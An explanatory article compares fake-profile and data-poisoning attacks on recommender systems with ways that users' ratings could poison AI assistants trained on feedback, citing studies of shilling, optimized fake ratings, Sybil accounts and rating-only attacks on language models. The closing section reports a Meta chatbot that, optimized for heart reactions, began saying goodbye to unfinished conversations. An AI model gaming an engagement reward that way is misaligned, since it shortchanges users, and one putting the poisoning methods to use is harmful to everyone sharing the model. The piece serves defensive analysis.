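# What fake-user attacks on recommenders teach about AI assistants trained on user feedback

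## How recommenders and assistants learn from their users

A recommender predicts which items a person will like, based on many people's ratings or behaviour. Online shops, film services and news sites use recommenders to choose what each visitor sees. For more than twenty years, attackers have tried to manipulate those choices with fake profiles, which are accounts and ratings created to distort the predictions.

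An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests or carries out tasks for its users. Some companies train their assistants partly on deployment feedback, meaning signals from ordinary users of the released product, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or a follow-up message. Anyone who can open an account can therefore add to the training data, just as fake users could add ratings to recommenders. How far the lessons from recommenders apply to assistants depends on how each kind of system uses the feedback it receives.

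### Filling in a table of tastes

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from other people's. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described an early version for Usenet, a network of discussion groups with far more articles than anyone could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted their ratings for articles they had not opened, on the premise that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. The researchers treated this as filling in the empty cells of a table of ratings by person and article.

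Here is an invented table of that kind, with films in place of articles:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

To fill Ana's empty cell, the system first calculates the correlation between her ratings and those of each other person, on a scale from −1 to +1. Ben likes what Ana likes, but less strongly, so his correlation with her is +1. Cleo's tastes are exactly opposite to Ana's, so hers is −1. Dev's ratings are unrelated to Ana's, so his is 0.

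Next the system subtracts each person's average for the first three films from their rating of film D and multiplies the difference by the correlation. Ben rated the film one point above his average. Cleo rated it one point below hers, which raises the prediction because she and Ana disagree. Dev's 5 has no effect. The weighted result is one point above Ana's average of 3, so the system predicts a 4.

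Later recommenders compress the table through matrix factorization. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explained this approach, which was behind the leading entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The method gives every user and item a vector, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. Each number in a film's vector measures how much of some trait the film has, and the matching number in a user's vector measures how much that user likes the trait. The system infers the traits from the ratings, so some resemble comedy versus drama but others make no sense to people.

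The system predicts a rating by multiplying the user's vector and the film's vector number by number and adding up the results. In practice it also corrects for popular films and for users who are hard to please. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and a user named Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the prediction is 3.9 before accounting for his particular tastes. If Joe's vector is (0.5, −1.0) and the film's is (1.0, 0.3), their product is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2, which raises the prediction to 4.1.

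One common way to find the vectors is to go through the known ratings one by one, compare each with the current prediction, and adjust the user's vector and the film's vector slightly to reduce the error. *Titanic* has only one vector, which the system uses to predict every user's rating of the film. When Joe rates *Titanic*, his rating therefore slightly changes the predictions for other users.

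Stars and thumbs are explicit signals, ratings that a person gives on purpose. Recommenders also use implicit signals, behaviour that the system treats as approval or disapproval, such as purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements. Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret, because a person may, for example, buy a book as a gift. Koren and colleagues suggested giving less weight in training to doubtful observations, including those that may come from adversarial users trying to tilt an item's ratings.

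### How a rating changes a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model asked for the capital of Australia a hundred times might answer Canberra 95 times and Sydney 5 times. The model has no table cell in which to store a rating. Training instead changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, which also produce its answers to every other question.

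*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three traditional stages of training a language model. The model first learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. It then trains on examples of instructions with suitable responses. The third stage, preference tuning, uses human feedback to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The older method uses a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will rate highly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe how people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will choose. Under the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points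 higher has an 88 per cent chance. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. False ratings would affect the assistant indirectly, by distorting the scores the reward model gives to new answers that no user has rated.

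Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can train a model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the probabilities the starting model gave them. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by present standards), DPO did at least as well as the established methods.

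A product's users normally see one answer and a thumbs-up button, so asking them to compare pairs is awkward. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO trains the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a reference point that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting state. It maximizes the modelled satisfaction people get from each answer, whereas DPO fits the choices they made between answers.

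Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that marks on single answers are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons between answers. Their method, KTO, trains on these marks, and it matched or beat DPO, which trains on comparisons, on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90 per cent of the approved answers. KTO therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it can also use a stranger's single click as a training example.

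How a training method handles contradictory ratings matters a good deal for poisoning. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can end up favouring the answer that a minority preferred, if the starting model already leaned strongly towards it. With raters split 60 to 40 and the setting that restrains drift from the starting model at 0.1, their condition requires a starting model that favours the minority's answer by about 58 to 1. KTO, in its default form, moves towards the majority's answer. That is reassuring for common questions, but the proof defines the majority among ratings of a single prompt, so an attacker with a handful of accounts could be the majority on a subject that few honest users ask about.

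### Strangers in the training data

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by inserting or altering some of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who control some of a recommender's users and let the system train on what those users do. An attacker may want to make recommendations worse in general, or to push a particular item up or down. The attacker usually cannot see the training data or the algorithm, has a limited budget, and must avoid standing out.

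A fifth person added to the film table could give films A, B and C the same ratings as Ana (5, 1 and 3) and give film D a 1. Their correlation with Ana would be +1, and her predicted rating for film D would drop from 4 to 3.

In 1994, Resnick and colleagues saw a natural safeguard against dishonest ratings, since a reader who rates dishonestly gets worse predictions. This safeguard works for people who use the system to find things to read, but not for accounts that exist only to rate, because nobody uses their recommendations. Assistants have even less of this protection, because a false rating goes into a model that everyone shares and barely affects the rater personally.

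GroupLens also let readers rate under pseudonyms, which hid who they were but still showed when two ratings came from the same person. This works only if each person keeps to one pseudonym. Sybil accounts, a term from work on peer-to-peer networks, are many accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people. *The Sybil Attack* showed that one party with many identities can control a substantial fraction of such a network. It concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. A company that runs a recommender or an assistant is a central authority, though. It can ask for a phone number or a payment card, but it has to make extra identities hard to obtain without driving honest users away.

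The threat to an assistant depends heavily on what the attacker can control. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a rating-only attacker, who chooses the prompt and the rating while the model writes the answer. A privileged attacker can put chosen prompts, answers and labels directly into the training data. Much of the earlier research on poisoned preference data assumed an attacker who controlled both the query and the response, so its results may overstate what an ordinary user could do.

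A fake user of a recommender picks the item and the rating, which together make up the whole record. An attacker who can only prompt an assistant and rate its responses controls less of the record, because the model writes the response. But the prompt is free text, so the attacker can use it to narrow what the model is likely to write.

Hillel and colleagues argue that user feedback is not necessarily safe, though developers have generally considered it a low risk for three reasons. Many honest ratings should dilute a few false ones, preference tuning supposedly affects tone and style more than knowledge, and users cannot dictate the text that enters training. Recommender operators could have made the first argument too, but how much dilution helps depends on how many honest people rated the same thing.

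### Where the two settings differ

A recommender's users rate items that already exist, such as films, so its operator can list every item, watch for one that rises suddenly, and inspect the accounts behind the rise. An assistant writes its answers on request, and the exact text a user rates may never appear again. A false rating therefore helps an attacker only if it also affects the answers to other people's questions, and the attacker cannot be sure that it will. Attacks are also harder for the operator to detect, because there is no catalogue of answers to watch.

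Recommenders often learn from new ratings continually, so an attacker may see results soon and adjust. Many assistants instead change in batches. Hillel and colleagues describe providers that collect feedback and update their models periodically. Between updates, a company could examine the data and test the new model before releasing it. But if a poisoned batch passes those checks, the resulting model reaches every user at once.

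The last difference is that a rating of an assistant's answer may concern a fact rather than a taste. Ana can love a film that Cleo hates, and a recommender can serve both of them well because it makes a separate prediction for each. When two raters disagree about a fact, one of them is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should have information about the misconception, but nobody wants it to present the misconception as true in half of its answers. Preference tuning makes approved answers more likely whatever the reason for the approval, with no check on whether they are true. However, a company can check approved answers against a standard outside the ratings by looking up whether they are true, at least for the claims it thinks to check. It has no comparable way to look up whether a five-star film rating was sincere.

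An assistant's exposure to these attacks depends on which user signals enter its training. A company that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only for usage statistics is not exposed through them. If some signals do enter training, the risk depends on how many false ones would have to survive filtering to change an answer, and on how the cost of producing them compares with what the change would be worth to somebody. An attack that needs thirty accounts also leaves very different traces from one that needs thirty thousand, which affects whether the company could detect either in time. Safeguards can also remove useful feedback, because a filter strict enough to drop every rating that departs from the majority would drop the rating of a specialist who correctly marks a popular answer as wrong.

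## How fake users distort a recommender

In a recommender's database, a fake profile is one more row of ratings. The attacker gives the target item the highest possible score to promote it, or the lowest to demote it. The remaining ratings, which researchers call filler, make the account resemble a real person's. Some profiles also rate a few very popular items that many real users have rated, because a recommender can compare two accounts only on items both have rated.

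Researchers call this practice shilling, from the word for a seller's accomplice who poses as a happy customer. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes some early commercial cases. Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted new films with quotes from critics who did not exist. Amazon had found at least twice that people were abusing its recommenders, and eBay repeatedly had to deal with users who bought good ratings from other members. None of these cases shows how much a given number of fake accounts can change recommendations, so researchers have had to run experiments.

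### Four kinds of fake profile

The standard attacks differ mainly in their filler, and therefore in what the attacker has to know.

| Attack | Ratings other than the target's | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random scores around the site's overall average | The overall average and spread of ratings |
| Average | Random scores around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
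| Bandwagon | Top scores for a few very popular items, random scores for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top scores for items that one audience likes, low scores for others | Which items that audience likes |

The filler scores in a random profile are unrelated to the merits of the films, so the profile's correlation with any real user is close to zero, apart from chance. An average profile correlates positively with nearly everybody, because its scores follow the films' average ratings and most viewers rate widely admired films above widely disliked ones.

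The extra knowledge is often easy to get. Lam and Riedl used data from MovieLens, a film recommender that their research group ran. MovieLens showed users the average rating of each film, as did the Internet Movie Database. For the random attack, Lam and Riedl drew scores from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matched the ratings on MovieLens. An attacker could estimate both numbers from a sample of users' ratings.

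A bandwagon attack takes even less preparation, since bestseller lists and box-office charts show what is popular. Many real users have rated the same blockbusters highly, so the fake profile overlaps with a large audience. A segment attack targets a smaller audience. To promote a new horror film, for example, the attacker might give top scores to famous horror films and low scores to romances and cartoons. The profile then resembles those of horror fans, who are already the most likely to watch the film. Narrow targeting also attracts less attention. Lam and Riedl point out that a lover of classical music might get suspicious if a recommender suggested a heavy metal album.

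### From plain averages to similar users

Suppose a site shows each film's simple average rating. A film with 20 honest ratings averaging 3.0 has a total of 60 stars. Ten false five-star ratings add 50 stars, which raises the average to 110/30, or 3.67. A film with 2,000 honest ratings and the same average has 6,000 stars, so the same ten ratings raise its average only to 3.01. Raising it to 3.67 would take 1,000 false ratings, which is half the number of honest ones, the same proportion as for the first film.

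Ten fake ratings that barely move the plain average of a film with 2,000 ratings can move a collaborative filtering prediction much further, because collaborative filtering doesn't count everyone equally. In the user-based system that Lam and Riedl tested, the prediction for Ana comes from only the 20 people most similar to her among those who have rated the film. If her average rating is 3 and those 20 neighbours all gave the film their own average score, the system predicts a 3 for her. Now suppose ten fake profiles, each with an average of 3 and a 5 for the target film, displace ten of those neighbours. If all 20 are equally similar to Ana, her prediction rises by (10 × 2 + 10 × 0) ÷ 20 = 1 star, from 3 to 4.

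Ana has never rated the film, so the system has to predict her rating. Fake profiles influence that prediction through their filler ratings, which agree with hers on other films. To displace real people, the profiles must agree with her more closely than those people do, which is hard when the film has 2,000 honest raters, many of whom will share her tastes. If only 12 real people have rated the film, eight of the 20 places are empty, and fake profiles can fill them if they meet the system's minimum similarity. Popularity therefore still protects an item, though less directly than with plain averages.

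An item-based recommender compares films with each other instead of comparing people. To predict Ana's rating of a new film, it finds films she has already rated that get similar ratings to the new one, then averages her scores for them, giving the most similar films the most weight. Fake users can make the target film look similar to films Ana loves, but they can't change her ratings of those films. In matrix factorization, the fake ratings affect every user's predicted rating through the target's vector.

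All users of an assistant trained on feedback share one model, so there is no neighbourhood of similar users for a fake account to enter. An attacker can influence the model without resembling anybody, and would need filler of this kind only to avoid detection.

### What 100 fake accounts did to MovieLens data

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, from one with no ratings to one with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. To measure exposure, they counted how many of the 22 films appeared in a user's top 40 recommendations. They used 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table shows the results of the smallest and largest attempts to promote the films, with the number of fake users given as a percentage of the number of real users.

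| Recommender | Attack | Fake users | Average rise in predicted rating | Increase in top-40 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 25 (0.3%) | 0.50 stars | 711% |
| User-based | Random | 100 (1.3%) | 0.83 stars | 1,649% |
| User-based | Average | 25 (0.3%) | 1.03 stars | 1,286% |
| User-based | Average | 100 (1.3%) | 1.30 stars | 1,918% |
| Item-based | Random | 25 (0.3%) | 0.03 stars | 150% |
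| Item-based | Random | 100 (1.3%) | 0.07 stars | 229% |
| Item-based | Average | 25 (0.3%) | 0.36 stars | 158% |
| Item-based | Average | 100 (1.3%) | 0.47 stars | 117% |

The percentage increases in exposure look enormous partly because the starting figures were small. Before the attack, the user-based system put an average of 0.57 of the target films in each top-40 list. After the strongest attack, the average was roughly 11, more than a quarter of the list. The item-based system started at 0.24 and stayed below one target film per list in every promotion attack. Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based systems, which in many domains gave recommendations at least as good as those from user-based systems.

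Knowing each film's average rating helped attackers considerably against the user-based system, where 25 average profiles raised predictions more than 100 random ones did. It mattered less for exposure on the item-based system, where 100 random profiles increased top-40 appearances more than 100 average profiles did, even though the random profiles moved predicted ratings by less than a tenth of a star. A small shift can move a film onto the list if it was just outside, so a study that reports only predicted ratings may miss the gain in exposure that matters to a seller.

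Attempts to make films appear less often in recommendations had mixed results. Adding a hundred average profiles cut the target films' top-40 appearances by 75 per cent on the user-based system and 71 per cent on the item-based one. But random profiles that gave the target films the lowest score made the item-based system recommend those films more often, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why. An attacker who knows little about the system may therefore get the opposite of the intended result.

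Obscure films were the easiest to promote on the user-based system. The number of ratings a film already had accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in how much its recommendations rose in the strongest attack. New films are obscure by definition, and their producers have the most to gain from extra attention. One reviewer suspected that a neighbourhood of only 20 people was too easy for fake users to fill. Lam and Riedl repeated some tests with 500 neighbours and found that the larger neighbourhood was very slightly easier to manipulate overall. A larger neighbourhood doesn't protect a film that only a dozen real people have rated, because it also has room for all the fake users.

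These attacks were crude in one respect. The system gave less weight to similarities based on few shared films, so Lam and Riedl had each fake user rate every film in the database, and an operator could easily notice accounts like that. On the other hand, the system's average error rose by at most 0.023 stars in any attack, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could miss a successful one. (Detectors of fake profiles get their own section below.)

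The damage may also spread after the fake users stop. In an earlier experiment that Lam and Riedl describe, people's film ratings tended to shift towards the prediction the site showed them, even when the researchers had manipulated it. A prediction distorted by fake users could therefore skew honest users' ratings, which the system would also learn from.

### Choosing fake ratings by calculation

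Random and average profiles are recipes that ignore how the particular recommender learns. Later researchers asked which fake ratings would be best for the attacker and treated the question as an optimization problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, worked this out for matrix factorization. Write R for the real ratings, F for the fake ones and θ for the numbers that the recommender learns, which are the user and item vectors. The problem then has two levels:

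- **Outer level:** choose F, within the budget, to make G(θ(F)) as large as possible.
- **Inner level:** θ(F) is the set of vectors that best fits R and F together.

G measures the attacker's success. It can be the sum of all real users' predicted ratings for the target when the goal is promotion, or the total change in the system's predictions when the goal is sabotage. Li and colleagues also combine the two, so that an attacker can promote one item while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible. The budget limits the number of fake users as a fraction of the real ones, how many items each may rate, and how extreme the ratings may be. It can be very small. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, lists an attack that injects a single fake user.

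The two levels make the problem hard because nobody can measure the effect of a set of fake ratings without first training the recommender on it. There are also far too many sets to try. An attacker can choose 20 films out of 1,700 for one account to rate in about 10⁴⁶ ways, before deciding what ratings to give them. Even the inner level has no guaranteed best answer, because training a matrix factorization model can end at any of many local optima.

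Li and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They pick each fake user's filler films at random and start with random scores. Then they train the recommender and calculate a gradient, which shows how much G would rise or fall if each fake score went up slightly. They adjust all the scores in the direction that increases G, bring any that leave the allowed scale back within it, retrain, and repeat until the scores settle.

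The gradient is hard to compute because a fake score affects G only through training. But once training has reached the best fit, small changes to the vectors no longer reduce the error. If a fake score changes slightly, the vectors must move to where this is true again, which gives an equation for how far they move.

In a simplified version with one number per user and one per film, raising a fake user's score for a film by one star shifts the film's number by about u ÷ (λ + S). Here u is the fake user's number, S is the sum of the squared numbers of everyone who rated the film, and λ is a small constant that keeps the numbers from growing too large. As with plain averages, the shift shrinks as more honest users rate the film. If every user's number is 1 and λ is negligible, the shift is 1/21, or about 0.05, for a film with 20 honest raters and one fake, and 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, for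 a film with 2,000 honest raters and one fake.

Influence functions, a closely related shortcut, estimate without retraining how a trained model would change if its training data included one more example or gave an existing example slightly more weight. The calculation roughly divides the example's pull on each parameter by how firmly the rest of the data holds that parameter in place. The estimate is most reliable for small changes and may become less accurate when an attacker adds many ratings at once.

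Fang, Yang and colleagues observed in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) that earlier attacks either ignored the recommendation algorithm or suited one particular type. They studied attacks on recommenders that represent users and items as a network. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), Fang, Gong and Liu studied attacks on matrix factorization systems that show each person a short list of recommendations. They used influence functions to find the users with the most influence on a given target item, so that the attack could concentrate on them. Their attacks outperformed existing ones.

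Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) describe *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* as the first systematic study of poisoning in recommenders built on deep neural networks. They too treated the choice of ratings as an optimization problem, aiming to get target items recommended to many users. Their attack beat existing ones on three real datasets of different sizes, so a more complex model was evidently not enough protection by itself. The attack still beat the others when the recommender used a fake-user detector.

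### How much the attacker is assumed to know

Li and colleagues tested their method on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings, 138,000 users and 27,000 films, keeping only users who had rated at least 20 films. Across different shares of fake profiles, they found that calculated ratings moved the target's predicted score further than random ones and distorted the system more. In the most damaging version, the fake users chose films at random, so a statistical test could tell their choices from those of real users. The test could not detect a second version, which imitated real users' choices and was slightly less effective.

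The experiment measured predicted ratings and errors, so it doesn't show how many more people would have seen the target in their recommendations. It also gave the attacker full knowledge of the learning algorithm and its settings, and the attacker used the real ratings to calculate the attack. Li and colleagues admit that this seems extreme. They defend it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and add that insiders can leak such details.

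That is a sensible way to find the worst case, but the principle covers a system's design, not its secrets, and a table of every user's ratings is closer to a secret. An outsider would have to collect public ratings and train a substitute model, and the resulting fake profiles would probably work less well on the real system. Lam and Riedl's attacks needed only published averages, so their results are a better guide to what an ordinary seller could have done against a system of that kind.

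The gap is even wider for assistants. The two-level problem has the same form, with preference tuning as the inner level, but each trial would require tuning a large language model on data the attacker can't see. An attacker who can only rate answers also doesn't write the answers that go into F.

### Tests on live services

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) attacked YouTube, Google search and Amazon by polluting real users' histories instead of creating fake users. When someone visited their web page, it sent requests in the background through the visitor's browser, so the service recorded views or searches the visitor had never made. This changes only what that visitor sees.

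On fresh YouTube accounts, the attack placed the researchers' chosen videos beside all 114 test videos. Among 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw at least one promoted video in the suggestions on each of three viewings. On Google, the quickest form of the attack improved the position of 371 of 846 pages that were already on the first page of results, but the effect lasted at most four further searches or ten minutes. On Amazon, the attack got best-selling products into the recommendations about 78 per cent of the time.

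One part of the YouTube test did depend on other people's behaviour. The researchers uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch them one after the other. After 65 views of one video and 68 of the other, YouTube associated the two strongly enough for the attack to work. The volunteers were real people, but YouTube would have had little reason to treat an attacker's accounts differently.

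*Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) continues research on polluting real users' histories. It applies influence functions to recommenders that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. The method outperformed the alternatives in the paper's tests, but the paper leaves more efficient ways to estimate influence to future work. An operator who looks only for fake accounts would miss this kind of attack, because the accounts belong to real people.

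Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, showed that false behaviour can also change what everyone sees. They attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which are based on how often visitors view two items in the same session. In the formula they take from YouTube's published description, the similarity of two videos is the number of joint visits divided by the product of their total views. For any given video, a second video with 200 views and 20 joint visits is as similar as one with 2,000 views and 200 joint visits. An attacker therefore needs few false visits to make a little-known item look similar to another, although YouTube excluded the least popular videos.

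The researchers first compared attackers with three levels of knowledge in a simulation with 100,000 items. The best-informed attacker knew how many joint visits each pair of items had. The middle one saw only the recommendation lists and each item's popularity, and the least informed saw only the lists. Even the least informed attacker had almost a third of the effect of the best informed. When the simulated service showed view counts only in ranges of 2,000, the middle attacker's effect fell by about 40 per cent.

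On live services they had to work with public information. YouTube showed view counts and recommendation lists, while eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn showed only the lists. On each service they tried to promote 20 items and demote 20 others, using software on a single computer. They spent about a week estimating what they didn't know and three weeks on the attacks. On YouTube they injected about 2,400 false joint visits every 12 hours, about 100,000 in total.

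By the end of the attacks, each promoted YouTube video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, which together had over 600,000 views. More than half of the attempts on individual videos succeeded. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared in the lists of more than 20 others on average, and promoted people on LinkedIn gained about 15 appearances. The attacks on eBay reached fewer items and failed more often, which the researchers attributed to the site's hidden view counts. eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users than to anonymous visits, so the researchers had to register ten accounts by hand.

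These are the most realistic results of the group, because the researchers had no access to the services' data and the services were running their normal defences. But the researchers counted appearances in lists, not clicks or sales. They also avoided the hardest targets. On YouTube they tried only to get into the recommendation lists for videos with between 500 and 10,000 views. Amazon based its lists on views only for products with fewer than about five purchases in a certain period, and on purchases for the rest. Yang, Gong and Cai did not attack the purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products.

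## Tracing which user signals reach an assistant's training

The attacks on live recommenders could work only through behaviour that the services counted. An assistant's users also produce many kinds of signal, so judging its exposure to similar attacks starts with tracing whether each one is used in training.

### Seven questions about a signal

1. Who can send it: anyone with an account, paying customers or only the company's staff?
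2. What does the company record: the click alone, the rated answer or the whole conversation?
3. What does the company filter out before training?
4. Does the signal train the assistant directly, or does it train a reward model that then scores other answers?
5. How much does it count beside other signals, such as the judgments of paid annotators?
6. How often does the company release an updated model?
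7. Does the updated model go to everyone or only to some users?

Filtering and sampling determine the retention rate, the share of submitted feedback that a company uses in training. A low retention rate reduces an attacker's share of the training data only if the rate is lower for false feedback than for honest feedback. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 false ratings out of the 100,000 that the company receives in a month. If the company trains on a random tenth of them, about 100 false ratings get through, but they still make up 1 per cent of the training data because sampling removes honest ratings at the same rate. If a filter first catches half of the false ratings and no honest ones, about 50 get through and their share falls to roughly 0.5 per cent.

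### What the terms allow

OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. For the API, the service through which developers build on OpenAI's models, the company collects feedback on answers only if the account's owner has turned sharing on.

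When someone clicks a thumbs button, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. The same applies to commercial customers who send feedback. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone has copied it into the chat.

A thumbs-up can therefore give the company every prompt the user wrote and any text the user pasted, as well as the rating. Anthropic also removes user and customer IDs from feedback before using it. This protects privacy but could make it harder to notice later that one account sent hundreds of ratings, so any limit per account would have to be applied before the IDs are removed.

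These terms establish what the companies may do, but not how many ratings enter training, how much each one counts, or whether a thumbs-up acts as a reward or only helps staff find conversations worth studying. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal for an update in April 2025. Rated conversations are also used outside training. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, used them to track changes over time because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary chats.

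### How few answers get a rating

Users rate fewer than 1 per cent of answers, according to published figures from two companies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. A random sample of 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations with it in nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and about 2 per cent of conversations contained a rating. In Meta's AI chatbot, users give a Love reaction, a heart, to about 0.1 per cent of the model's messages.

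The 372 Google developers gave an average of about half a rating each. The users in Lam and Riedl's MovieLens data had rated an average of 134 films each, though over no fixed period and on a site built for rating films. A fake account there could therefore submit a hundred ratings and look ordinary. An account that rated ten of the coding assistant's answers a day would submit 630 ratings in nine weeks, about three times as many as all the developers together. Such an account would be very influential unless someone counted ratings per account, which would make it easy to spot.

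The few people who rate answers may also be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that people may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or bad, so rated conversations may differ from ordinary ones. A filter that compares ratings with typical traffic could wrongly flag that difference as an attack.

### Cursor's updates within hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, takes its feedback from users' behaviour instead of rating buttons. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how each acceptance or rejection becomes a reward. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, though it doesn't show a suggestion for every request.

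In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15 points on average. A suggestion with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15 on average, so training teaches the model not to show it. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

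The calculation works only with responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new ones. Releasing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users mainly saw fewer suggestions they didn't want, since the number they accepted would barely have changed if they worked as much as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

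Someone trying to distort Tab would be a rating-only attacker, able to write the surrounding code and accept or reject the model's suggestions. Honest users would heavily outnumber the attacker's accounts. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Tencent Cloud make an average of 273 completion requests each a day with a similar tool. A thousand fake accounts working at that rate would send about 0.07 per cent of Tab's daily requests. Their share could be far larger for code that uses an obscure software library, just as a few fake profiles have more effect on a film with only a dozen ratings.

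Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, learns from a wider range of responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, tests the result, and releases it to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. In a comparison with live users, the updates to Composer 1.5 increased the share of its edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent.

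Both changes are small, and the researchers call the training signal noisy. The large batches they need to make progress also dilute any single user's influence on a given update. But a short cycle lets an attacker see the effect of false signals the same day and adjust, much as on a recommender that learns continually. Cursor has not published Composer's full list of rewards, their weights or any limit per account. It is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. If each version learned only from its own organization, outsiders would lose their influence over it, but a dishonest insider would have fewer honest colleagues to outweigh.

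### Two ways of using reactions at Meta

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a Love reaction. The researchers also considered thumbs ratings, but Love reactions had the strongest link with users coming back in their second week.

The training set had a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a Love. If none of the loved examples appears twice, they came from roughly 100 million messages. Raising the share of loved answers from 0.1 to 10 per cent made each one count about a hundred times as much, relative to other answers, as it would have in a random sample. If a thousand false Loves all entered this set, they would make up 0.1 per cent of all examples and 1 per cent of the loved ones.

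The researchers did little filtering and kept adversarial examples. They had noticed that users rarely love a refusal, even an appropriate one. Removing unsafe examples with a light filter hardly helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward during the final training. A third reward, for helpfulness, came from the preferences of paid annotators. The table shows the weights for three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the results when real users tried them.

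| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimized version of the assistant started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Although nobody was attacking the system, a habit visible in one message per thousand spread through the reward model to conversations where no one had reacted to anything.

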